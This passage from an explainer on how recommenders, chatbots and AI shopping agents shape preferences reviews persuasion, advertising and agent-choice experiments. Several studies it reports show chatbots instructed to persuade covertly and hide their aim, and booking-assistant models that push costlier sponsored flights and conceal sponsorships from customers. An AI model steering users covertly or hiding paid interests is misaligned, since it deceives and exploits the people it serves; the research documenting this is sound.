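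The effect is probably limited. Many recommenders predict only the next click or the next few minutes of viewing, so they gain nothing directly from a taste that takes weeks to develop. Tastes may also change too slowly for a system to recover the clicks it gives up while cultivating them. In the chess example, each video has to raise the click rate by more than about 1 percentage point for the plan to gain clicks overall within 20 rounds, and the taste must not fade between sessions. A system can often get clicks more easily by finding what people already like, as the Chinese app apparently did.

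But these limits are weaker on the largest platforms. An experiment would need about 40,000 people in each group to reliably detect a 1-percentage-point change in a click rate near 50 percent, and the Chinese app has more than 400 million daily users. It shows each of them about 400 videos a day, so a new taste that took 100 videos to produce a net gain could do so within hours.

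## How does hidden steering compare with visible advertising?

Advertisers also try to change what people choose, but people can usually tell. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" above a kettle knows that the seller paid for the placement, and she can take the seller's claims less seriously. If a shopping assistant praises the same kettle in return for payment from the seller, without disclosing the payment, she has no such reason for doubt. We might therefore expect hidden steering to influence choices more than advertising does, but that depends on how much people discount persuasion they recognise and how much advertising changes what they buy.

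### Recognising persuasion

Marketing researchers call this kind of self-defence "persuasion knowledge". Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and use this knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. Recognising a tactic can change what a message means. A shopper may believe a friend who says that a kettle is the quietest on the market, but if she finds out that the friend earns a commission, she hears the same claim as a sales pitch.

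*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers on paid promotion in media such as blogs, games and television programmes. When the promotion was disclosed, people resisted it more, found it less credible and thought less of the brand. Recognising that something was an advertisement helped people remember the brand but did not affect how much they liked it, whereas understanding that it was meant to persuade them did affect liking. A label that only identifies an advertisement may therefore do little to protect people. People also have to see the label, and *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising*, a review of 21 studies by Boerman and van Reijmersdal, found that few noticed disclosures.

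*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared hidden and disclosed persuasion by chatbots in an experiment with 1,500 adults in Britain. It measured each person's support for a government policy, on a 100-point scale, before and after they talked to a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

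The label made no difference, probably because at least 98 percent of people in every group already knew that they had been talking to an AI. People who read the instructions thought of more counterarguments, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts, but their opinions still moved about half as far as the others' did. The researchers had picked policies on which people had been easy to persuade in an earlier study, so the figures don't describe political opinions in general.

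A warning can also change what people think of a system without reducing its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people. Explicit warnings that an AI tended to flatter its users slightly lowered participants' trust in it but did not protect them from its influence.

### How much advertising changes what people buy

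Most advertising for established brands has a small effect on sales. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated the effect of television advertising for 288 brands of packaged goods sold in American shops. In simplified form, their model is

$$\log Q_t=\beta\log(1+A_t)+\text{other factors},\qquad A_t=\sum_{\tau=t-52}^{t}\delta^{\,t-\tau}a_\tau$$

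Here *Q* is a brand's sales in week *t*, and *a* is the amount of advertising in a given week. *A* is the sum of the past year's advertising, with older weeks given less weight at a rate set by *δ*. *β* is approximately the elasticity, the percentage by which current and future sales rise when advertising rises by 1 percent.

The median elasticity was 0.014, so a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1 percent more. The mean was 0.023, and two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier reviews of published research had reported averages above 0.15, and an elasticity of 0.15 would mean an 11 percent rise in sales from the same doubling. Experiments on 141 brands in the 1980s, which randomized which households saw the advertisements, had found an average of 0.05 for established products.

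Companies advertise more when and where they expect to sell more, so simply comparing sales at different levels of advertising would exaggerate its effect. Shapiro and colleagues instead used chance differences in when advertisements ran. Television stations sell most slots well in advance, often in bundles, so a brand cannot fully control which week its advertisements run in each city. This method is less reliable than a randomised experiment, but the results were similar under many alternative versions of the model. For more than 80 percent of the brands, an extra week of advertising cost more than it earned.

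For a similar reason, search advertising can look more effective than it is. People who click on an advertisement often meant to buy anyway. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments at eBay in which the returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates. Advertisements on searches that included a brand name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because most of those people would have visited the site anyway.

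More recent research suggests that conversation persuades people better than conventional advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements on political issues. But participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation, while the television estimates cover everyone in a city. Most of those people already knew the brands, and some left the room during the advertisements. This difference in attention may partly explain a large effect in a chatbot experiment and a small one on television.

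### The eBook experiments

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared hidden and labelled promotion in the same shop. In the experiment, 2,012 American eBook readers browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and each chose one to receive. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. If the promotion had no effect, people would have chosen a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

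One group used an ordinary search page, which showed ten books at a time with the two sponsored ones at the top. Everyone else talked to a chatbot built on one of five language models. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored. For some people, it put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the rest, it was told to persuade them to choose the sponsored book. Some of these people saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels on the screen, some had a chatbot that was also told to conceal what it was doing, and the others had neither condition.

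Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. People also chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and chose again after learning which books had been sponsored.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score | Change in the share keeping their book |
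|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| First in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion by the chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuasion with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

#### Placement and words

Placement alone had little effect. On the search page, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was not significantly different from chance. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first, the share was higher than chance, but not significantly higher than on the search page. When the chatbot kept the same layout but also tried to persuade people, the share rose by another 34 percentage points. The results did not differ significantly between the five language models.

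Placement had a weak effect here but a large effect on clicks in the Google experiment. The difference may be that people click on a search result with little thought, whereas these readers were choosing a single book to receive and may have looked at several before deciding. On Expedia, too, position affected which hotels people opened but not whether they then booked them. The estimate for the search page is also imprecise, and the true figure could be as high as 26.5 percent.

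The chatbots used superlatives or emotional language far more often for sponsored books than for other books. However, the two tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats and warnings to the other books and describing them so flatly that there was no reason to be interested. Salvi and colleagues compare this to "selective neglect". The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal. For example, a chatbot could have said less about the alternatives after someone showed interest in the sponsored book.

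#### The cost of concealment

The labelled sales pitch worked better than the concealed one, by 15 percentage points. The comparison is fair because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups within the same experiment. The chatbots that had to hide their aim made less effort to connect the sponsored book to the person's tastes, and they described the other books almost as fully as the sponsored one. Even so, the concealed pitch comfortably beat both kinds of placement, and its detection score was much closer to theirs than to the labelled pitch's.

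The evidence about the label is weaker. People who saw the warning and labels chose a sponsored book 5.7 percentage points less often than people who got the same pitch without them. Chance could explain that difference, but the true reduction could also have been as large as 12 points. The comparison is also less reliable because the researchers tested the unlabelled version two weeks earlier, in a separate experiment.

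A "Sponsored" label may matter less than the chatbot's instructions did in the British experiment because it doesn't show people how the chatbot is trying to influence them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the advice they were getting. Readers may also have understood the label and not minded, since a publisher's payment doesn't make a book worse.

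Most people who failed to detect the promotion suspected nothing. Only 22 percent of those who got the unlabelled pitch and 15 percent of those who got the concealed one reported any bias. Those who noticed something were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

#### Did people want the books?

In each group, 30 to 39 percent of people kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had generated "genuine conviction", because people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money more often.

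Another explanation is that most people did not care much which book they got. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot nearly everyone took the cash when offered two dollars. As in the Bing experiment, many people seem to have had weak preferences, and someone who likes two books about equally is easy to steer between them. She would then be as willing to keep the sponsored book as the one she would have picked otherwise. The experiment did not test participants' taste in books afterward, so it is evidence that their choices changed a lot, but not that their preferences changed.

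When people learned about the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The drop was no smaller among those who had seen the labels throughout. Most people stood by their choice, though some may have done so only to avoid admitting that a chatbot had influenced them.

### Advertisements within a chatbot's answers

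People can also fail to notice a label. In an earlier experiment, reported in *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning a trip or writing a cover letter. Some used a version without advertisements. The others used one that worked products into its answers, with or without a disclosure modelled on the one in Google's search results. About half of those shown the disclosure did not notice it, and only a handful clicked on it.

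Most people in the advertising groups noticed that the chatbot mentioned products, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions". Among people who used GPT-4o, the more capable of two language models, those who got unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than those who got none. Some participants mistook the links to sponsors' websites for references. People who saw the advertising disclosure trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to follow its suggestions.

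These results are consistent with the persuasion knowledge model, but each combination of chatbot and language model had only about 30 users. The study also relied mainly on ratings and comments, involved no real purchases, and used two language models that are now far out of date. The eBook experiments provide much better evidence about what people choose, and the label made less difference in those experiments.

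Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that Microsoft began running advertisements in its chatbot in 2023 and that OpenAI was introducing them in ChatGPT. OpenAI said advertisements would not alter the chatbot's answers. The eBook experiments suggest that this promise matters more than where the advertisements appear on the screen.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

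A shopping experiment that lasts a few minutes may understate the effect of hidden steering, because a system people use every day can repeat its message for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The voters spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week with it, on any subject they liked.

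A randomly chosen group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot. In the final survey, some people in this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

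Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert argument would have changed support by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation by 21 points.

Part of the gap arose because the chatbot rarely had an opening. It raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of its conversations with the covert group, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject at all. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter it, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. If covert argument affects only the people it reaches, then

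$$\text{effect on the whole group}=\text{share reached}\times\text{effect on those reached}$$

The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.07 (0.034 / 0.51). The open conversation's effect was still five times as large. The fact that the covert chatbot reached fewer people with the argument therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the rest comes from what happened once the subject came up. In conversations that mentioned basic income, the covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

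Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people answered the survey questions immediately afterwards. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. The effect on opinion was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.2 standard deviations after three weeks, several times the effect of covert argument.

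The open chatbot changed people's minds even though they knew it was trying to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade than other people rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. Knowing its intent may have made its arguments less effective, as it did in the British experiment, but a long and well-informed argument can evidently still persuade people who are somewhat suspicious.

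People who used the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than others rated the ordinary one, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but more would notice the steering.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues. But their instructions were deliberately restrained, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, which the researchers did not try. The covert effect they found is about as large as that of ordinary campaign advertisements on how voters see a candidate.

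In both this experiment and the eBook experiments, concealed persuasion was harder to detect than open persuasion but also weaker, because a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion cannot say much. The absolute effects differed enormously between the experiments, probably for two reasons. People who ask a chatbot to recommend a book or a kettle give it a chance to persuade them every time, whereas few people bring up economic policy. It is also easier to change which of several acceptable books someone picks than to change their view of a policy they already oppose.

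### Leaving products out

A shopper can use persuasion knowledge only if there is a message to doubt. If a shop leaves out a kettle, she sees no claim to question and there is nothing to label, so omission should be harder to resist than an advertisement or a biased description.

Omission can also have a large effect on sales. In the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, hiding Amazon's own brands raised the share of shoppers choosing other major brands by about a tenth. In the television study, doubling advertising would have raised the median brand's sales by about 1 percent. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from a shopping task and the other from years of ordinary sales. Both figures also measure what people bought, not what they came to prefer.

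None of these experiments compared how omission and advertising affect later preferences. The chatbots in the eBook experiments played down rival books but still displayed them, and people decided within minutes whether to keep their choice. The Amazon experiment hid products for up to eight weeks but did not advertise anything to a comparison group. Researchers could make the comparison by hiding a kettle's closest rival from some shoppers, advertising the kettle to others, leaving a third group alone, and later offering everyone the full range.

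## What changes when an AI agent does the choosing?

A shopper who sends an AI agent to buy a kettle may never see the search page. The agent reads the ranking, the advertisements and the "best seller" badges, and she sees one kettle or a short list. The agent's pick becomes her default, and she doesn't know which other kettles it passed over. Her chance of ending up with kettle *j* is

$$P(j)=a\,P_{\text{agent}}(j)+(1-a)\,P_{\text{self}}(j)$$

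where *a* is the share of the agent's picks that she accepts, and the other two terms are the chances that the agent picks the kettle and that she picks it herself after rejecting the agent's suggestion. If the agent also pays, *a* is close to 1, and any bias in its choices passes almost entirely to her. Many shoppers are still uneasy about giving up that much control, according to Bartholomew (2026), a law professor at the University at Buffalo.

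Most of the research so far has studied the agent's behavior. Researchers place agents in shops, control what appears on the page, and record what the agents choose.

### A simulated shop

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. In each trial, an agent received a picture of the page and a request to pick a good product for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges to estimate how much each affected the agent's choice.

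The October 2025 version of the paper covers Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models often concentrated their choices on a few products, though not always the same ones. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two picked it about 25 percent of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. If everyone delegated their shopping to these models, those brands would lose even the customers who would have liked them best.

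Position mattered too. The table shows how often each model would pick a product from each position if all eight products were identical, calculated from the researchers' estimates. Without position bias, every figure would be 12.5 percent.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second column | 27% | 12% | 8% |
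| Top row, third column | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth column | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, first column | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, second column | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, third column | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, fourth column | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, as people tend to favour the top of a list, but each favoured a different column. If users accept nine in ten of GPT-4.1's picks and spread their other choices evenly across the products, about 35 percent of them will get whichever product is in the top left corner.

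Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when they received the products as a plain text list, so it does not come from how the models process images. In the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

If an agent would otherwise pick a product 10 percent of the time, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent across the three models. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised it from 10 percent to 20 percent with GPT-4.1, 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

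An advertiser can still gain, because payment usually buys a better position as well as a tag. By the same estimates, if a product with a 10 percent share moved from the bottom row to the top and received the tag, its share would rise to about 25 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, but only to about 11 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Agents sometimes missed a better deal. When one of several otherwise identical products cost 1 percent less, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it 9 percent of the time. When one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29 percent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Missing a 1 percent discount costs the owner little, and the models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

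Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agent. The researchers had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. On average, the product's share of choices rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points.

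#### Updates and newer models

During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured products in the bottom row, with the finished version, which favoured the top row. Market shares also shifted sharply, although the products and the shop stayed the same. Human shoppers have position biases too, but millions of them don't change their habits on the same day, as AI agents can when the model they share is updated.

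The latest version of the paper, revised by Allouah and colleagues in December 2025, again reports that position biases vary between providers and model versions, and that updates can drastically change market shares. A poster on this version, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues from the same team, includes GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. These newer models also had different position biases, avoided products tagged as sponsored and favoured those the shop endorsed.

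This shop is much simpler than a real one. The team acknowledges in its slides that the agents could not read reviews, scroll, open other pages or go back to compare two products, and that they knew nothing about the person they were buying for. An agent that has to decide from a single picture may rely more on position than an agent that can investigate.

### Agents that can investigate

In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared agents with human field data over 7,000 sessions, using five language models at various levels of reasoning effort. The agents searched more extensively than people. They were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings than higher-ranked ones, but rank affected them less than it affected people.

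Unlike the human shoppers, the agents were also least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a bias that researchers call "lost in the middle". More reasoning effort reduced this bias in every model that had it. Position affected which listing the agents chose mainly when reasoning effort was lower. An operator that saves money by limiting how long its agent reasons may therefore also make it more biased, and the owner is unlikely to know which setting her agent uses.

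These results suggest that the large position effects in the simulated shop came partly from deciding at a glance. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so the difference could have other causes.

#### Badges, ratings and endorsements

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested a wider range of models. Their software, ABxLab, edits each web page before the agent reads it. In over 80,000 trials, agents compared two products on separate pages and put one in the basket. In some trials, the software added a line to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick.

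Ten of the 17 models came from OpenAI: GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, each in standard, Mini and Nano versions, GPT-4o and its Mini version, o3 and o4-Mini. The others were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and DeepSeek-R1. Thirty people also each made 50 choices from the same pairs. For some of the models, the table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

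| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line | Added line, with equal prices and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 61 | 24 | 19 | 39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 65 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | Not tested |

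GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model, chose the first product shown. Most of the others chose mainly by rating. When the two ratings were equal, they chose mainly by price, and when prices were equal too, most models followed the added line. In these closer comparisons, 13 of the 17 models also showed a significant order effect, usually in favour of the product shown second.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more easily swayed than people. But choosing the better-rated of two similar products is sensible, especially for an agent that knows nothing else about what its owner wants. The comparison with people is also imprecise, because only the effect of the added line was statistically significant.

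Percentages can also exaggerate how strongly an agent responds to a cue. Suppose two kettles are identical and an agent always breaks the tie in favour of the one with a badge. The badge raises that kettle's share from 50 to 100 percent, even if the agent would choose the other kettle to save one cent.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, deal with this by measuring cues in money. They raised the price of the product with the cue until agents chose it only half the time:

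$$PE=\inf\{\,g : S(g)\le \tfrac12\,\}$$

Here *g* is the extra price as a percentage, *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the agent still chooses the product, and *PE*, the price equivalent, is the smallest *g* at which that share falls to half. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, six cues looked almost equally strong at equal prices, each getting its product chosen at least 95 percent of the time, but their price equivalents ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. On a $50 kettle, the weakest cue would be worth 80 cents to the seller and the strongest $10.70.

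The models in that audit, such as GPT-4o, are mostly older than those in ABxLab, so the exact figures will have changed. The method still shows which cues could cost an owner real money and which only affect the choice between equally good options.

Users can override some of these cues by stating what they want. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, adding such a recommendation to a product had almost no effect. But the instructions had all-or-nothing effects. Agents told that the user was on a tight budget chose by price and largely ignored everything else. A user who asks for a quiet kettle could therefore get one that is quiet but bad in every other way.

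### The same choices for everyone

Agents could also make people's purchases more alike. Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, asked recent frontier models to recommend products in 161 categories, and in 28 of them every model most often chose the same product first. In other cases, the recommendation seemed to depend on who made the model. Anthropic's Fable and Opus models tended to recommend Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and OpenAI's Sol and Astra models tended to recommend OpenAI's Codex, though GPT models sometimes recommended Claude.

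A shared favourite can be a good choice, since one product may be the best in its category, but more is lost when people's tastes differ. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested whether delegation reduces the distinctiveness of a person's choices, meaning how unusual they are compared with everyone else's, and the diversity of that person's own choices.

To measure diversity of topic, they used entropy, which is highest when choices are spread evenly across categories:

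$$H=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log_2 p_i}{\log_2 k}$$

Here *k* is the number of categories and *p* is the share of choices in each. A list of films spread evenly over six genres scores 1, and a list split evenly between two of those genres scores 0.39.

The first study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed, and the researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. A generic agent, which had no information about the user, chose pages that were more popular than the random picks (*d* = 0.21). A personalised agent, which had a description of the user and ten other pages the user followed, favoured popular pages much less (*d* = 0.08), but it reduced topic diversity more than the generic agent did (*d* = 0.31 against 0.21).

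The second study gave a different result for personalised agents. In it, 348 people picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150 each, and agents built on GPT-5-mini chose from the same catalogues. The personalised agents worked from a summary of each person's ChatGPT history.

| Agent in the second study | Distinctiveness, compared with people's own choices | Diversity of topic | Psychological diversity |
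|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Much lower (*d* = −2.20) | Higher (0.29) | Higher (0.29) |
| Personalised | Higher (0.74) | About the same | Lower (−0.18) |

Psychological diversity was based on how much the items differed in a language model's representation of them. In this study, the personalised agents did not make people's choices less distinctive, but they narrowed the range of each person's choices on one of the two measures.

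People in the second study browsed catalogues that were either in random order or sorted by a generic or personalised version of ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. Letting the agent choose made a much larger difference, at least when the agent was generic.

Matz and colleagues also found that agents chose more popular and less varied items when they picked one at a time than when they picked a whole list at once. This matters because people usually buy things one at a time. An agent that buys a book a month may choose the safest option each time, whereas one that chooses twelve books together can see if they are all thrillers.

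A distinctive list may also not suit the person who gets it. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual picks from their personalised agents. They were more likely to when the agent had seen their actual choices in the same field, especially if the agent chose the whole list at once.

### Agents with a sponsor

The agents described so far had no reason to favour anyone but the user. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) tested 23 language models that did have a reason. Each acted as a booking assistant for a travel company, whose instructions suggested, but did not require, giving priority to airlines that paid the company a commission.

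In the first test, a customer asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In the second, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88 percent of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time.

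The table shows averages for five of the newer models. The last two columns count only cases in the second test where the model brought up the sponsored flight.

| Model | Recommended the costlier sponsored flight | Concealed the price | Concealed the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% |
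| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% |

No model did well on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the expensive flight, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast most often disclosed the sponsorship, but also most often recommended the expensive flight. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves, so a customer who checked those statements would have found no errors.

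Models also recommended the costlier, sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64 percent on average) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent). Reasoning increased the gap, mainly by making models recommend that flight more often to richer customers.

Instructions to put the customer first helped with many models but not all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time even after the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interests.

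These results differ from those in the simulated shop, where agents avoided sponsored products, and the difference probably depends on who tells the agent about the sponsorship. In the simulated shop, the agent read a label on the shop's page and could treat it as a reason for doubt. Here, the agent's own operator asked it to favour sponsors. An agent may therefore protect its owner from a shop's advertising while steering her towards products whose sponsors pay its operator. The flights and customers were invented, so the rates describe how models respond to such instructions, not how often real companies give them.

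### Paying more on a chatbot's advice

Most people still make the final choice themselves, and advice can affect what they spend. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal report a laboratory experiment in which 265 participants made real purchases. Each had 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items.

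People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched for themselves, but the products they bought had no better ratings on Amazon. The increase was largest with the steering version, at more than one euro on average. Chatbot users also found the task harder and trusted the chatbot less than the other group trusted ordinary search, so enjoyment does not explain the extra spending.

Zac and Gal think the main reason is that people saw different products. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots suggested well-known brands, which often cost more. The steering version also used slightly warmer language. It told one person looking for a black T-shirt that a slightly more expensive one "could make a difference in comfort and style".

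Average ratings are a crude measure of quality, since most products on Amazon score well and buyers may value a brand for reasons that ratings do not capture. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people paid more without getting higher-rated products. In the eBook experiments, chatbots changed which book people took, but the choice did not affect what they paid.

Spoken advice may have a similar effect. In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela (2026) found that people were more likely to choose a premium upgrade when they used a voice assistant instead of a screen or mouse. They suggest that listening to options takes up mental effort that people would otherwise use to weigh the price.

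An agent that finds a better product could still save its owner money or trouble. But sellers can respond by raising prices, and *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) points out that this can offset what shoppers gain from a better match. An experiment with fixed prices cannot measure that response.

### What delegation might do to preferences

The experiments so far concern what agents pick and what people buy. Delegating choices to an agent could also affect what people want later, in at least two ways.

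People may learn less about the alternatives when an agent chooses for them. Most of the Google users who came to like Bing had to use it first, and a shopper whose agent always buys the same coffee never finds out about the others. Suppose instead that her agent tries a new brand on one purchase in fifty, while she would do so on one in five. Over ten purchases, her chance of trying at least one new brand is 18 percent with the agent (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 89 percent if she shops for herself (1 − 0.8¹⁰). She could go on preferring her usual coffee only because she has tried nothing else.

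Delegation need not have this effect. Wadi and Ma's agents searched more widely than people, and the generic agents in Matz and colleagues' second study chose more varied films and books than people did. An agent could find a coffee its owner would never have come across. The owner may also keep looking around if the assistant only advises. In the experiment described in NIM's *From Clicks to Conversations*, shoppers with a conversational assistant still browsed, filtered and compared products in the usual way.

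Alternatively, people may learn less about themselves. In the experiments by Donkers and colleagues, accepting a default influenced later choices less than actively choosing the same option did. If the agent bought the coffee, the shopper has even less reason to treat the purchase as a sign of what she likes, so her tastes may become less settled or stay as they were.

These two effects would lead to different behaviour once she stopped using the agent. If she had learned little about other brands, she would probably keep buying the agent's choice until something led her to try another. If she had never come to think of the agent's choice as her own, a small discount might make her switch. Both effects could occur together, since someone who knows little about the alternatives may also not care much about the brand she has.

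The agent's picture of its user could also drift. A personalised agent may learn from past purchases, but once it has made most of them itself, they reflect its choices as much as the user's preferences. Matz and colleagues found that agents narrowed people's choices more when the agents relied on earlier choices in the same field. Those earlier choices were ones people had made for themselves, so the study did not test what happens when an agent learns from its own choices.

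There is almost no long-run evidence on how choices made by AI agents affect what people want. Allouah, Cherep, Wu and their colleagues tested agents that were not acting for a user, and Cherep and colleagues caution that their results do not directly forecast effects on society. Matz and colleagues compared lists of choices but did not study people who had lived with an agent's picks, and Zac and Gal observed a single purchase. Bartholomew argues that automated shopping could quietly erode the economic, psychological and social benefits of shopping on one's own terms, but this is a prediction. OpenAI announced that people could buy products inside ChatGPT only in September 2025, so tastes that take years to form have had little time to change.

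## When is shaping preferences in this way wrong?

Changing what people want isn't wrong in itself. Friends and teachers often do it, and few people regret having learned to like olives or opera. A shop also can't avoid influencing its customers, because every list of products has an order and every form has some outcome for people who change nothing. And if people partly work out their preferences while choosing, as Dhingra and colleagues suggest, there may be no earlier preference for the shop to respect.

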